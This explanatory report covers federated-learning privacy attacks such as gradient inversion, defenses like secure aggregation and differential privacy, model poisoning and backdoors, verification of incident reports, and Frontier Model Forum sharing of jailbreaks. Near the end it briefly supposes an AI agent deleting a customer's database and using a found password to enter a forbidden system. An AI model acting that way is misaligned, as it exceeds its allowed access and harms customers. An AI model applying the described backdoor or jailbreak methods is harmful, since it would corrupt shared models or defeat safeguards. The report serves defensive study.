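An attacker who has the first record can run it through a copy of the model, work out its share of neuron 2's update and subtract that share before dividing. Without the subtraction, the division would give a meaningless blend of the two events. The attacker can then use each recovered record to recover others in the same way.

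### Two experiments with opposite results

*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2026) used the search method against three object detectors, the kind of model that could find hazards in a street scene. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) used division and subtraction against a much simpler network. In the results below, the attacker sees one fleet's update after a single training step and does not tamper with the model.

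| | Valadi and colleagues | Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi |
|---|---|---|
| Model | YOLOv8-nano, RetinaNet and DETR | Two-layer network with a fully connected first layer of 1,000 neurons |
| Images per update | 1 | 64 to 1,024 |
| Result in normal training | Noise or faint color from all three detectors | 99.7% of images recovered from batches of 64, 94.7% from 128, 17.5% from 256 |

The second set of figures is for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Recovery varied a lot between collections. With batches of 128, the same attack recovered 67% of the small photographs in CIFAR-10 but under 2% of the handwritten digits in MNIST.

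#### Architecture

The detectors begin with *convolutional* layers, which slide small filters across the image. A filter's update therefore sums contributions from thousands of patches, and dividing it by the bias would give a blend of patches instead of a picture. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi leave such models to future work.

Engineers are unlikely to build a hazard detector like the network in the experiment. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so a fully connected first layer with 1,000 neurons would need about 150 million weights, nearly 50 times as many as in all of YOLOv8-nano.

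#### Training mode

Many image models rescale the values inside each layer. In training mode, YOLOv8-nano does this using the average and spread of the current images. In inference mode, which engineers normally use after training, it uses stored values. Valadi and colleagues found that a search could recover a faint but visible image from a YOLOv8-nano update if the fleet trained the model in inference mode. They attribute this to the fixed rescaling, which simplifies the relationship between image and update. The search could not recover a visible image from RetinaNet or DETR in either mode.

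Fleets can avoid this weakness by checking one setting, whether the rescaling is frozen. The check matters because engineers often freeze the rescaling when they adapt a trained model to new data, as is usual with RetinaNet and DETR.

#### Type of attack

A failed search is weaker evidence than a successful calculation, because a better search might succeed. Valadi and colleagues therefore tested whether the attacker had any useful direction to follow. At points between random noise and the true image, they compared a step toward the true image with ten random steps of the same size. For YOLOv8-nano in training mode, at least one random step reduced the mismatch more than the step toward the true image did in 97% of comparisons. The figures for RetinaNet and DETR were 88% and 91%. An attacker who started from noise would have had little to guide the search toward the true image.

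However, they tried only one target image in each setting, and their attacker had no prior knowledge of what the images might look like. They argue that whoever runs the server in a privacy-sensitive project may lack it too. That is plausible for hospital scans but much less plausible for street scenes, since anyone can train an image generator on public driving footage. Several of the researchers also work for Scaleout Systems, which sells federated-learning software and benefits if customers consider it safe.

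#### Camera images and telemetry

Camera images seem reasonably hard to reconstruct from model updates if fleets use modern detectors in training mode and put more than one image in each batch. Swin-T, an image classifier, leaked part of an ImageNet photograph when it trained on that image alone, but almost nothing when Valadi and colleagues added a second image.

Telemetry, such as speeds, positions and braking, is more exposed because engineers often feed tables of numbers into fully connected layers. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi tested their attack on motion data from smartphones, the closest data in their experiments to telemetry. The attack recovered every record from batches of 64, 47.5% from batches of 128 and 11.5% from batches of 256. When the server could choose the biases, using some similar data, the attack recovered complete batches of up to 512.

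Attackers can check whether a reconstructed row of numbers is genuine, even though they can't tell by looking, as they could with a picture. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's method checks each record against the update before accepting it, and Diana and colleagues developed another such check for servers that tamper with the model. An attacker can also use physics to rule out false records. *Gradient Inversion in Federated Reinforcement Learning* (He and Anle, 2025) describes an attack that reconstructed records from control and driving tasks by requiring each situation to follow plausibly from the one before it. The attacker already had 0.3% of the training data.

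Rare failures may be the easiest records to steal. In one batch of 256 images, the subtraction method recovered 61, most of which had activated neurons that other images seldom activated. An image that is unusual to the network need not show a dangerous event, but a fleet's strangest near misses could well be unusual in this way. If a fleet trains on only its three latest failures, the small batch also makes them easier to recover. Mixing those failures with hundreds of ordinary records and taking many training steps before sending the update should make recovery harder. The exact attack assumes a single step, although other researchers have recovered some data from longer training.

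### The Swedish hospital pilot

In 2022 two Swedish healthcare providers, Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital, wanted to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They set up federated training with AI Sweden's support and tested it without real patient data. The Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection (IMY) advised them on the law that autumn.

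Two healthcare providers chose federated learning so that neither would see the other's patient records. But IMY's *Federerad maskininlärning mellan två vårdgivare* (2023) concluded that training could still disclose personal data, because one provider might attack the shared model.

In *membership inference*, the attacker compares the model's answers for two groups, patients from the attacker's own training data and invented patients. The attacker uses the difference to judge whether a particular person was in the other provider's data. Everyone in the data has heart failure, so a correct guess reveals a diagnosis.

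In *model inversion*, the attacker makes up a patient record and changes the age, length of stay and other details until the model predicts readmission with near certainty. IMY says that the resulting record probably belongs to a real patient. That seems too pessimistic, because a model that has learned general patterns will also be confident about many high-risk patients who don't exist.

The providers thought an attack would take a specialist a few weeks and succeed only in some cases. IMY still found that they would disclose patient data to each other. Swedish law generally keeps such data secret, and IMY did not assess whether an exception applied. It stressed that other forms of federated learning might be different.

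Valadi and colleagues say the project went no further as a result, and they argue from this case that people may abandon useful projects when they misjudge gradient inversion. But IMY's report concerned two other attacks, on a model trained on tables of patient data, so evidence that image detectors resist gradient inversion would not have settled IMY's concerns.

In January 2025 IMY recommended more government funding for research on privacy-enhancing technology, which includes federated learning. The Swedish government agreed in its reply, *Integritet och ny teknik 2020–2024* (2026), that investing in such methods could promote AI while protecting privacy. A government inquiry concluded in its June report, *En stärkt förmåga till modern datadelning* (2026), that public bodies should use these methods more, and it proposed exploring differential privacy in healthcare.

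None of this reverses the 2023 finding about the two providers. IMY had already suggested then that developers could add noise or limit overtraining, which makes a model memorize individual patients. The change is mostly one of emphasis, from whether a particular project was lawful to how to make such projects safer. AI Sweden's *Information driven healthcare* reports that the pilot also led to LeakPro. Developers can use LeakPro's software to test how much a model leaks before they share it.

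### Secure aggregation

The server needs only the sum of the fleets' updates, so the fleets can hide the individual ones. In a common form of secure aggregation, each pair of fleets agrees on a secret random number, then one fleet adds it to its update and the other subtracts it from its own. The table shows this for a single weight, with the changes written as whole numbers. Fleets A and B have agreed on 50, C and A on 20, and B and C on 8.

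| | True change | Random numbers | Number sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet A | 12 | +50 − 20 | 42 |
| Fleet B | 30 | −50 + 8 | −12 |
| Fleet C | −5 | +20 − 8 | 7 |
| Sum | 37 | 0 | 37 |

The random numbers cancel, so the server gets the correct sum without learning any fleet's true change. For a weighted average, each fleet first multiplies its change by its share of the images. Real systems use arithmetic that wraps around to zero at a large number, as in the trailer count, and can still finish the sum if a fleet loses its connection.

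With only two fleets, each can subtract its own update from the sum and get the other's, so this method alone would not have protected the Swedish providers from each other. The method also makes it harder for the server to spot a malicious participant.

Even in a larger group, the sum of the fleets' updates can reveal training images. If four fleets each calculate one training step from 32 images, their combined update is the same as one from a batch of 128. Against a network like Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's, an attacker could still recover about 95% of the images, but would not know which fleet had recorded each one. If eight fleets used 128 images each, the attacker would recover less than 1% of the combined batch of 1,024.

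The British government's *Cost-benefit awareness tool* distinguishes *input privacy*, which protects raw data during processing, from *output privacy*, which protects the results released afterward. Secure aggregation provides input privacy, but the finished model may still have memorized details of a patient or a near miss. Protecting against that requires a different method.

### Differential privacy and rare events

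Differential privacy limits how much a result can depend on any one protected unit, which might be an event, a person or a whole firm. For every possible result,

probability with the unit ≤ e^ε × probability without it

and the same holds with the two sides swapped. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. If ε is 1, including the unit can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that a certain near miss was in the data could become at most 73% sure after seeing the result.

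A pool can achieve this for a count by adding random noise from a Laplace distribution. The *scale* of the noise must equal the largest change one unit can make to the count, divided by ε. The noise's average size equals the scale, and it stays within three times the scale about 95% of the time. With ε at 1, the scale must be 1 to hide one event and 500 to hide everything from a firm that may contribute up to 500 events.

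| True count | 95% range when hiding one event | 95% range when hiding a firm's 500 events |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 3,997 to 4,003 | 2,500 to 5,500 |
| 3 | 0 to 6 | −1,497 to 1,503 |

Noise of scale 1 hardly changes a count in the thousands. But if the true count is 3, the published number will be closer to 0 than to 3 about one time in nine. With noise of scale 500, nobody could tell from the published number whether the failure had happened three times or never.

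The protection weakens as the same event enters more published counts. If it enters ten, each with ε at 1, the total ε can reach 10. Keeping the total at 1 would require ten times as much noise in each count.

#### Noise in training

To train a model with differential privacy, the software first limits how much any single record can change the weights, then adds noise to the update. Ren and Zhang show that, at a fixed learning rate, this noise can leave a gap in performance that more training does not close. Their upper limit on the gap quadruples when the noise doubles. They propose adding noise only at right angles to the update, which preserved more accuracy in their experiments. However, this method is designed only to stop attackers from reconstructing records, while differential privacy limits what attackers can learn by any method.

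Secure aggregation lets the server see only the sum of the firms' updates, which can reduce the noise needed to protect them. Without it, each of ten firms must add enough noise to protect its own update, and the sum contains about 3.2 times that much noise (the square root of ten). With it, each firm can add less, so that the combined noise is just enough to protect any one update. In tests on four public data sets, *A sandbox study proposal for private and distributed health data analysis* (2025) found that combining secure aggregation with added noise gave a significantly better balance of privacy and usefulness.

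Rare failures remain a problem, because differential privacy deliberately limits what a model can learn from one example. Suppose that, without any footage of overturned trucks, training has a 1% chance of producing a detector that recognizes them. If a fleet adds one recording and training protects each recording with ε at 1, that chance can rise to at most 2.7%. (The versions most common in training allow a tiny extra probability on top.)

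Fifty recordings could teach the model much more, because the guarantee applies to each one separately. But if all fifty come from one firm and the guarantee covers each firm's recordings as a whole, the limit is again 2.7%. A firm therefore can't hide everything it has seen and also teach the others about a hazard only it has met. It would do better to write a scenario description of the truck, since it could then choose exactly what to disclose.

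### Whose information needs protection

The right protected unit depends on whose information the fleets want to hide.

| | What could leak | What the noise must hide |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger | Trips and home address | All of that person's rides |
| Bystander | Face, number plate or presence at a crash | Every recording that shows the person |
| Language model user | Text of conversations | All of that user's conversations |
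| Firm | Its failures, where it operates and what its engineers consider dangerous | Everything the firm contributes |

Passengers and users have accounts, so a company can usually group records by person and limit each person's total influence. Protecting each conversation separately would not adequately protect someone who mentions the same illness in fifty of them.

Bystanders are harder to protect this way because fleet operators don't know which recordings show the same pedestrian, and several fleets may have filmed her. Noise that hides one recording protects the people in it only from what that recording would reveal. Blurring faces and number plates before training is simpler and prevents the model from leaking them.

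Blurring does not protect a firm's secrets, and neither does noise that hides only single events. If one firm contributes 500 failures of the same kind, that noise hides each failure but not the fact that the firm's cars often fail that way. Privacy authorities such as IMY deal with personal data, so firms would have to protect trade secrets through contracts and technical measures.

Secure aggregation would hide which firm contributed what, but a firm could still use the finished model to learn about the others' data. For example, a firm that has never filmed an overturned truck could test the model on pictures of one. If the model recognized the truck, the firm could infer that another participant had probably encountered one, and in a group of three it might easily guess which.

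## False reports and poisoned updates

False contributions can mislead a pool's members even when every contributor's data stays confidential. A company may make its own record look better than it is, an outsider may report incidents that never happened, and a participant in joint training may plant a hidden fault in the shared model.

### Who would corrupt a pool

A company that makes its safety record look better than it is can gain permits, passengers and investors, while its rivals miss the chance to learn from its failures. Companies usually do this by leaving something out, since they have little reason to invent failures of their own. In 2023, for example, Cruise sent NHTSA a report that omitted that its vehicle had dragged a pedestrian.

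An outsider who submits false incidents might be a competitor, a former employee with a grudge or an investor. In 2019 an investor betting against Tesla's shares asked NHTSA to investigate about 500,000 of its cars for sudden acceleration, citing more than 100 complaints. NHTSA denied the petition in January 2021. Wherever it had data from the car, it found that the driver had pressed the wrong pedal. Most of the drivers probably believed what they reported, but the case shows that someone with a financial interest can collect honest mistakes and use them to raise a false alarm.

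When anyone can submit a report, it is easy to deliberately submit a false one. In the early 2000s, a doctor tested VAERS, the American database of suspected vaccine injuries, by reporting that a flu shot had turned him into the Incredible Hulk. The report entered the database, and staff deleted it only after calling him and getting his permission.

A pool can accept outsiders' reports without treating them as facts. In September 2026 someone petitioned NHTSA, alleging that Tesla robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones, and linked to three videos. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists the three social-media reports separately from manufacturer reports, of which there were none. The agency opened an evaluation to decide whether to grant the petition.

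In joint training, the most worrying attack is a *backdoor*. The model behaves normally until it meets a particular trigger, such as an unusual object by the road, and then gives the answer the attacker chose. A cruder attack makes the model worse at everything. A participating company would risk ruinous lawsuits if anyone traced the fault to it, so the more likely culprits are a hostile employee or a criminal or foreign intelligence service that has broken into a participant's computers. There seems to be no public case of such an attack in a real safety pool, but this is only slightly reassuring, because competing vehicle makers don't appear to train shared models yet and the evidence on these attacks comes almost entirely from simulations.

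### How one update can dominate an average

Suppose five fleets train a shared hazard detector, and their updates would change one of its weights by 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.2 and 3.0. The mean is 0.72, more than three times the largest change the first four fleets proposed. Taking the mean puts no limit on the fifth fleet's influence, so if it had sent 30, the mean would have been 6.12.

Robust aggregation replaces the mean with a rule that one extreme value cannot move very far.

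| Rule | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Adds the updates and divides by five | 0.72 |
| Median | Takes the middle value | 0.2 |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest | 0.17 |
| Krum, a distance-based rule | Picks the update that is closest to its nearest neighbors | 0.1 or 0.2 |
| FLTrust, which uses a trusted reference | Compares each update with one that the server calculates from its own clean data | 0.15, if the server's own update is 0.15 |

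Krum gives each update a score, the sum of its squared distances to its nearest neighbors. With five participants and one presumed attacker, it counts two neighbors. The update of 3.0 scores 15.68 and each of the others scores 0.01, so Krum picks one of the others. In a real model, Krum measures distance across all the weights and adopts one participant's whole update, which wastes the other fleets' work in that round.

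FLTrust compares updates mainly by direction. It ignores updates that point away from the server's own update, gives more influence to those that point the same way, and rescales them all to the same length. A single weight can only move up or down, so FLTrust keeps the 3.0 update, which is in the same direction as the server's, but shrinks it to 0.15.

All of these rules need enough honest participants or a trustworthy server. If three of the five fleets colluded, they could choose the median. Krum needs more than 2*m* + 2 participants to withstand *m* malicious ones, so a pool needs at least five participants to withstand even one attacker.

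This is a serious limitation for companies, because few operate large fleets. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026) raises the same problem for hospitals. Researchers usually test robust rules on 20 to 100 simulated participants, while a real collaboration may have only a few hospitals. If the rule gives more influence to participants with more data, an attacker needs a large share of the data instead of many accomplices. Suppose three fleets have 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 images. A median weighted by image count will always equal the largest fleet's value, because that fleet holds 60% of the weight. A robotaxi pool that included Waymo could easily have the same problem.

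### When the outlier is right

Suppose instead that the fifth fleet is honest. It is the only one that has filmed overturned trucks, and the weight affects how strongly the detector responds to them. Its 3.0 may be the most useful update in the pool, but the median is still 0.2, just as it would be if the fleet had never met an overturned truck and had sent 0.2 like two of the others. A robust rule discards a rare but useful update as readily as an attack, because its only criterion is how far the number is from the rest.

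*A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025) points out that the median, the trimmed mean and Krum rely heavily on honest participants having similar data. As their data diverge, malicious updates become harder to tell from honest ones, according to *ProDiGy* (2025). *LEAN* (2026), which proposes a training method for participants with very different data, avoids having to tell them apart by assuming that everyone is honest.

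In *EnCAgg*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to keep honest updates that are outliers. Their server starts with at least two participants known to be honest, groups the other updates around theirs, and then searches for outliers that can plausibly be connected to the honest group. The method relies on their observation that malicious updates usually differ more from honest ones than honest ones differ from each other. It could help a fleet whose roads are somewhat unusual, but probably not the fleet that sent 3.0. Rival companies would also first have to agree on which participants to trust.

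A reference dataset helps only if it contains the hazard. If the server has no pictures of overturned trucks, its own update will not move the model toward recognizing them.

The most direct solution is to ask the fifth fleet for evidence. It could send a trusted third party a few recordings or write a scenario description, and the other fleets could check in a simulator whether their detectors miss the truck. If they do, the pool has good reason to train on the truck. The update could still have hidden faults, but the fleets could discard it and train on the scenario instead.

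### Experiments with malicious participants

Mia and Amini (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of Secure Federated Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Applications*, trained a traffic-light classifier across 20 simulated vehicles, five of them malicious, and tested 14 aggregation rules against seven attacks. With plain averaging, the classifier was 99.74% accurate without an attack and at least 97.97% accurate under six of the attacks, but its accuracy fell to 51.30% when the malicious vehicles exaggerated their updates. With the median or the trimmed mean, accuracy never fell below 98%. With Krum, it fell to 84.31% under an attack designed to defeat that rule.

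Some defenses did more harm than the attacks. Two of the 14 rules, FoolsGold and CONTRA, produced classifiers that were right only 51.20% of the time when nobody was attacking. Overall accuracy is also a poor test for hidden faults, because they are designed to affect few ordinary images. In an experiment on traffic signs, *Beyond Corner Patches* (Herath, Zhao and Bagchi, 2026) found that two malicious participants out of eight could plant a fault that survived all five aggregation rules tested.

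The effects were larger when cars learned to drive together. In *Securing Autonomous Vehicle Systems via Twin-Aware Federated Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026) had ten simulated agents learn by trial and error when to brake and accelerate on a virtual copy of a Baltimore highway. Two of the ten were malicious and knew every honest agent's update. The researchers then tested the trained car in more than 50,000 scenarios and measured how often it avoided a collision.

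| Aggregation rule | Attacks, out of eight, under which the car avoided every collision | Lowest no-collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 8% |
| Median | 4 | 7% |
| Trimmed mean | 4 | 7% |
| Krum | 3 | 2% |
| FLTrust | 3 | 8% |
| SecApp, the researchers' own defense | 8 | 100% |

Without an attack, all these rules reached 100%, while an agent that trained alone reached 89%, so honest cooperation made the car safer. But when the pool was poisoned, the plain average reached only 8% to 15%, and the honest agents would have done far better training alone.

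SecApp averages only the updates reasonably close to one that most agents roughly agree with. It still reached 100% with four malicious agents out of ten, but it performed much worse when they were the majority. It wrongly excluded between 0.4% and 3.8% of honest agents, depending on the attack. Those agents all practiced on versions of the same highway, so these exclusion rates are weak evidence of how SecApp would treat a fleet with unusual experience.

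The defense was also sensitive to a setting that controls how far an update may stray. At the best value it withstood all eight attacks, but at ten times that value it failed against two of them. An operator would have to choose the setting without knowing which attack to expect.

*Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why so many defenses fail. Robust aggregation and outlier detection work against updates that differ greatly from the rest. Retraining the combined model on clean data works against weak faults, but it cannot remove a strong one without overwriting much of what the model has learned. A fault of medium strength may survive either kind of defense used alone.

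Researchers tested image classifiers with 20 participants and a worst-case attacker who knew the defense and every honest update. Thirteen existing defenses failed against one to four malicious participants. Three combinations of outlier detection and retraining held in every test, with up to eight malicious participants. These combinations need an honest majority and a clean dataset about 1% to 4% the size of all the training data. If that dataset contains no overturned trucks, retraining might weaken what the model had learned about them.

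### Why other researchers find less danger

In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that experiments often exaggerate the threat of poisoning. They simulated 100 participants, 1% to 10% of them malicious. In each round, the server picked ten participants at random and took a plain average of their updates, with no defense against poisoning. The attackers could not see honest updates or scale up their own, and participants had different data, computers and connections.

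Several backdoors that had worked almost perfectly under idealized conditions became erratic. One succeeded on a set of shopping records but reduced the model's ordinary accuracy so much that an operator would have noticed. Others still worked well on images and text. Chen and colleagues also measured success over the last tenth of training instead of only at the end, so a brief lucky peak counts for less.

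Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how often an attacker takes part. A single malicious participant among 100 joins about one round in ten and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of joining five particular rounds in a row. In a pool of five companies, one malicious company would be 20% of the membership and would normally join every round, so company pools resemble the more alarming experiments in this respect.

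The worst-case attackers in the highway experiment and in *Hammer and Anvil* are probably too powerful to be realistic, because a company would not normally see its rivals' updates before sending its own. Companies also sign contracts and can be sued, unlike the anonymous owner of one phone among millions.

If individual cars took part instead of companies, a hacker who found a way into one car could perhaps use it on the entire fleet, since the cars run the same software. The share of malicious participants could then jump from almost nothing to a large fraction overnight, even though the assumptions made by Chen and colleagues might seem to fit cars better than companies.

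### Checking updates that nobody may see

A server must read the individual updates to calculate a median or compare distances. Secure aggregation hides those updates from the server, because an attacker might use them to reconstruct a fleet's recordings. In the example, the server would learn only that the five updates add up to 3.6. It could divide by five to get the mean, but it could not find the median or notice the 3.0, because many different sets of five numbers have that sum.

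The platforms available to companies reflect this conflict. Of the nine industry platforms that Chen and colleagues list, four offer secure aggregation and two offer a defense against poisoning, but only IBM's offers both.

A *zero-knowledge proof* can partly resolve the conflict by letting a participant prove a statement about hidden data to the server without revealing the data. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) explains that participants can use such proofs to show that an update stays within a size limit or that they carried out a training step correctly. The proofs take extra computing, so designers keep the statements simple.

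*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) describes a scheme in which each participant rescales its update to a standard length. The participant then sends a *commitment* to each number in the update and to the original length. A commitment hides a value from the server and prevents the participant from changing it later. Finally, the participant proves that the committed values are within the limits.

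Suppose the five fleets agree that no update may exceed 0.5. The first four can prove that theirs comply. The fifth fleet's update is 3.0, so it has to shrink it to 0.5 or stay out of the round. If it shrinks the update, the mean becomes 0.22 instead of 0.72, and nobody has seen any fleet's update.

Such a limit mostly slows participants down rather than stopping them. An attacker can still send a harmful update of 0.5 in every round, and an honest fleet can send updates of the same size to teach the others about overturned trucks. The honest fleet therefore keeps some influence, whereas under a median its 0.5 would have no more effect than 0.2. But a proof of an update's size doesn't show whether the fleet trained on real recordings, and a small update can still contain a backdoor.

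*SLVR* (2025) goes further by having several computers jointly test the hidden updates without any of them seeing an update. One test compares each update's size with a multiple of the median size. With a multiple of two, the limit in the example would be 0.4, so the update of size 3.0 would fail. Another measures how an update changes the model's accuracy on other participants' data.

The accuracy test might be less likely to reject the fifth fleet's update. If the update improves the recognition of overturned trucks and changes nothing else, the other fleets should see no loss of accuracy. But a well-hidden backdoor would also cause no loss, because the other fleets' data do not contain its trigger.

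Combining privacy with checks on updates also takes careful design. *Armadillo* (2025) describes a form of secure aggregation that works with existing checks and can finish its sum even if a limited fraction of participants try to disrupt it. It warns that some earlier methods had no proof that they stayed secure once designers added such checks.

### Checking incident records

Incident records are easier to check than model updates because a physical event usually leaves other evidence. The methods below work best together because each has gaps that another can partly fill.

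#### Signed logs

A car can attach a digital signature to each log entry so that anyone can later detect a change. It can also add a *hash* of the previous entry to each new one. A hash is a short code that changes if any part of the entry changes. If an engineer deletes the entries from the twelve seconds before a crash, the hash in the first entry after the gap will not match the last entry before it.

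A company that controls the signing keys could rewrite a car's entire log and sign it again. To guard against this, the car could send the latest hash to an outside body every few minutes. The hash would reveal nothing about the journey, but if the company later replaced the log, the two would not match. A signature shows only that the log is unchanged, so if the software mistook a cyclist for a shadow, the signed log will contain that error.

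#### Event recorders

Most new American cars have an *event data recorder*, which stores speed, braking and other measurements from a few seconds around a crash. NHTSA was able to reject the sudden-acceleration petition partly because this data showed which pedals the drivers had pressed. Recorder data depends less on the company's account than a written narrative does, and investigators can often retrieve it from the wreck.

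Recorders were designed for collisions that jolt the car. They usually save data permanently when an airbag deploys or the car's speed changes abruptly. A near miss does neither, and hitting a pedestrian may not slow the car enough to trigger a save. A few seconds of speed and braking data also don't explain why an automated system braked. To find out, investigators need the car's much larger driving log, which the company normally holds.

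#### Police and insurance data

A third party can match a company's reports with police reports and insurance claims by date, place and vehicle number. It can also use the overlap to estimate how many crashes are missing from both sets of records. Suppose a company reports 80 crashes, the police recorded 50 of its crashes, and 40 appear in both files. The company reported 80% of the crashes the police knew about. If it reported the same share of all its crashes, there were about 100, of which about ten appear in neither file.

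That estimate assumes that a crash in one file is no more likely than any other crash to appear in the second file. Serious crashes are more likely to appear in both, so the true number of missing crashes is probably higher. Outsiders would find it difficult to match records to the federal crash file because NHTSA removes the day of the crash and part of the vehicle number, but the agency itself could do it. Near misses usually leave no outside record to match. Many language model failures don't either, although business customers may keep their own logs.

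#### Audits

An auditor can compare a sample of reports with the original logs and recordings instead of relying on the company's summary. Regulators already examine the evidence behind other company statements. In September 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into the process and technical data that Tesla had relied on to certify that its Cybercab meets federal safety standards, according to the agency's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

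The auditor should choose the sample, because a company that chooses its own can supply its most careful reports. The company also should not know in advance which week the auditor will examine, or it can take unusual care that week.

### Why omissions are harder to find

Investigators can check an invented incident because the report gives a time, a place and a vehicle. They can ask whether the car was there and whether its log shows hard braking. They have no such starting point for an omitted incident, because a company that hid a near miss looks the same in the pool's file as one that never had it.

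Auditors can detect invented reports with far less work than it takes to find hidden near misses. Suppose a company files 100 reports and has invented ten of them. An auditor who thoroughly checks 20 reports at random has about a 90% chance of catching at least one invention. If the company has instead hidden ten near misses, each in a different hour of 100,000 hours of driving, an auditor who reviews 1,000 random hours has only about a 10% chance of finding any of them.

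An auditor with access to a company's logs could use software to list every hour with hard braking, a sudden swerve or a disengagement, and then check which of those events the company reported. This works only if the logs are complete, so the entries should have consecutive numbers and an outsider should hold their hashes. If companies also regularly filed "nothing to report" statements, like those California requires, an employee who knew of a hidden event could dispute a specific statement.

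Such a search would still miss a close pass by a cyclist the car never detected. The auditor would have to find the cyclist in the camera footage, perhaps by running a different company's detector on it.

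## The exchange among frontier AI developers

The companies that train the most capable AI models, often called frontier developers, exchange information confidentially through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Outsiders know what kinds of information its members may share, but almost nothing about what they have actually shared. The clearest known case of one developer learning from another's failure began with a public disclosure rather than an exchange through the Forum.

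### The agreement of March 2025

All members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information, according to the Forum's March 28, 2025 announcement, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The Forum now lists six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Under the agreement, they can share three kinds of information.

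| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that weaken a model's safety, security or normal working | A *jailbreak*, which is a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards |
| Threats | Attempts to break into a model or manipulate it | The methods a group of hackers uses |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause harm on a large scale | Helping someone to make a biological weapon |

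Jailbreaks are unusually easy to pool. Suppose a tester finds that a model will explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen if the request is disguised as a scene from a play. Engineers at the other five companies can paste the same prompt into their own models that afternoon. Unlike another company's sensor logs, the prompt needs no conversion, and it reveals little about how the first company built its model.

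It is less clear whether the agreement covers ordinary failures. If an agent deletes a customer's database with no attacker involved, this might count as a flaw in the model's normal operation. But the Forum's examples of vulnerabilities are all attacks, and it says it wants to focus on the most serious risks.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine purposes for which members may use the information they receive, including testing models, strengthening safeguards, preparing for incidents and training a model to close a known safety gap. A company could use a rival's jailbreak to fix its own model, but not to write an advertisement about the rival's weak safeguards. Other misuse would be hard to prove. For example, an engineer who has read about a competitor's unreleased model can't forget it, and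 might draw on it when planning the next product.

The Forum says that its legal and technical arrangements protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, but it has not published them. The exchange's narrow scope is probably a large part of how they do so, because companies can share jailbreaks without discussing prices, customers or training methods. Information about capabilities of concern is more sensitive, because a warning that a new model is good at cyberattacks also reveals to competitors how far its developer has got.

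### What the Forum says it has achieved

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported that its members had shared information about vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and had used it to improve their models' safety and security. According to *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Forum had also used their information-sharing agreement to write guidance and build test datasets for *dual-use* prompts, which are questions that either a student or a terrorist might ask. It planned to admit other frontier developers on a trial basis.

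None of this is easy to check, because the Forum hasn't published the agreement or said how many items were shared, how many members contributed or which faults they fixed. One company might have supplied nearly everything, and others might have sent in old jailbreaks that anyone could find online.

The Forum could answer some of these doubts without revealing any jailbreaks. It could publish the number of items shared each quarter, how many of the six companies contributed, and how long recipients typically took to fix a reported problem. NASA publishes comparable totals for its aviation reports and alerts.

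### Sharing evidence about copied models

Training a cheap model on the answers of a better one is called *distillation*. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all accused Chinese companies of doing this without permission. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that the most detailed account came from Anthropic, which attributed more than 16 million interactions through over 24,000 accounts to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. That averages about 670 interactions per account, few enough that a single account could look like it belonged to a busy customer.

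Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect such copying. Cooperation makes practical sense because a copier that loses its accounts at one company can open new ones at another. If the first company passes on the payment details or network addresses that linked the accounts, the second can check its own accounts for them.

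This sharing serves both safety and commerce, but the commercial motive is easier to see. US authorities estimate that copying costs American developers billions of dollars a year in lost revenue, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*. The safety argument is that a copy may acquire the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. That would depend on which answers the copier collected and how it trained its model.

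The agreement's category of threats seems to cover copying if using a model in breach of its terms counts as unauthorized access. Antitrust law may still limit what the companies do next. They would face less antitrust risk if each decided separately which accounts to close than if they agreed to refuse service to a competitor.

The episode suggests that rivals can use the Forum to exchange sensitive evidence quickly, though it doesn't show that they would be as open about their own models' failures. Developers have a commercial reason to report copiers, since doing so exposes someone else's misconduct and helps protect their own revenue. Reporting that their own model misbehaved could embarrass them and help only their rivals.

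### The case for keeping near misses voluntary

In its May 2026 brief, the Forum distinguishes three activities that people often confuse.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Continuously | After an event that meets a threshold | As soon as someone identifies an incident |
| Who | Developers, researchers and governments exchange findings | A developer notifies an authority | The developer's own teams, with outside help if needed |
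| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Oversight | Limiting the damage and recovering |

Sharing an incident is different from responding to it or reporting it. Suppose an agent finds a password in a customer's files and uses it to enter a system it was not supposed to touch. The developer's security team responds by shutting the agent down and changing the password. If the event is serious enough, the company's lawyers report it to the government. The company's engineers may also share how the agent found the password with other developers so that they can test for the same behavior.

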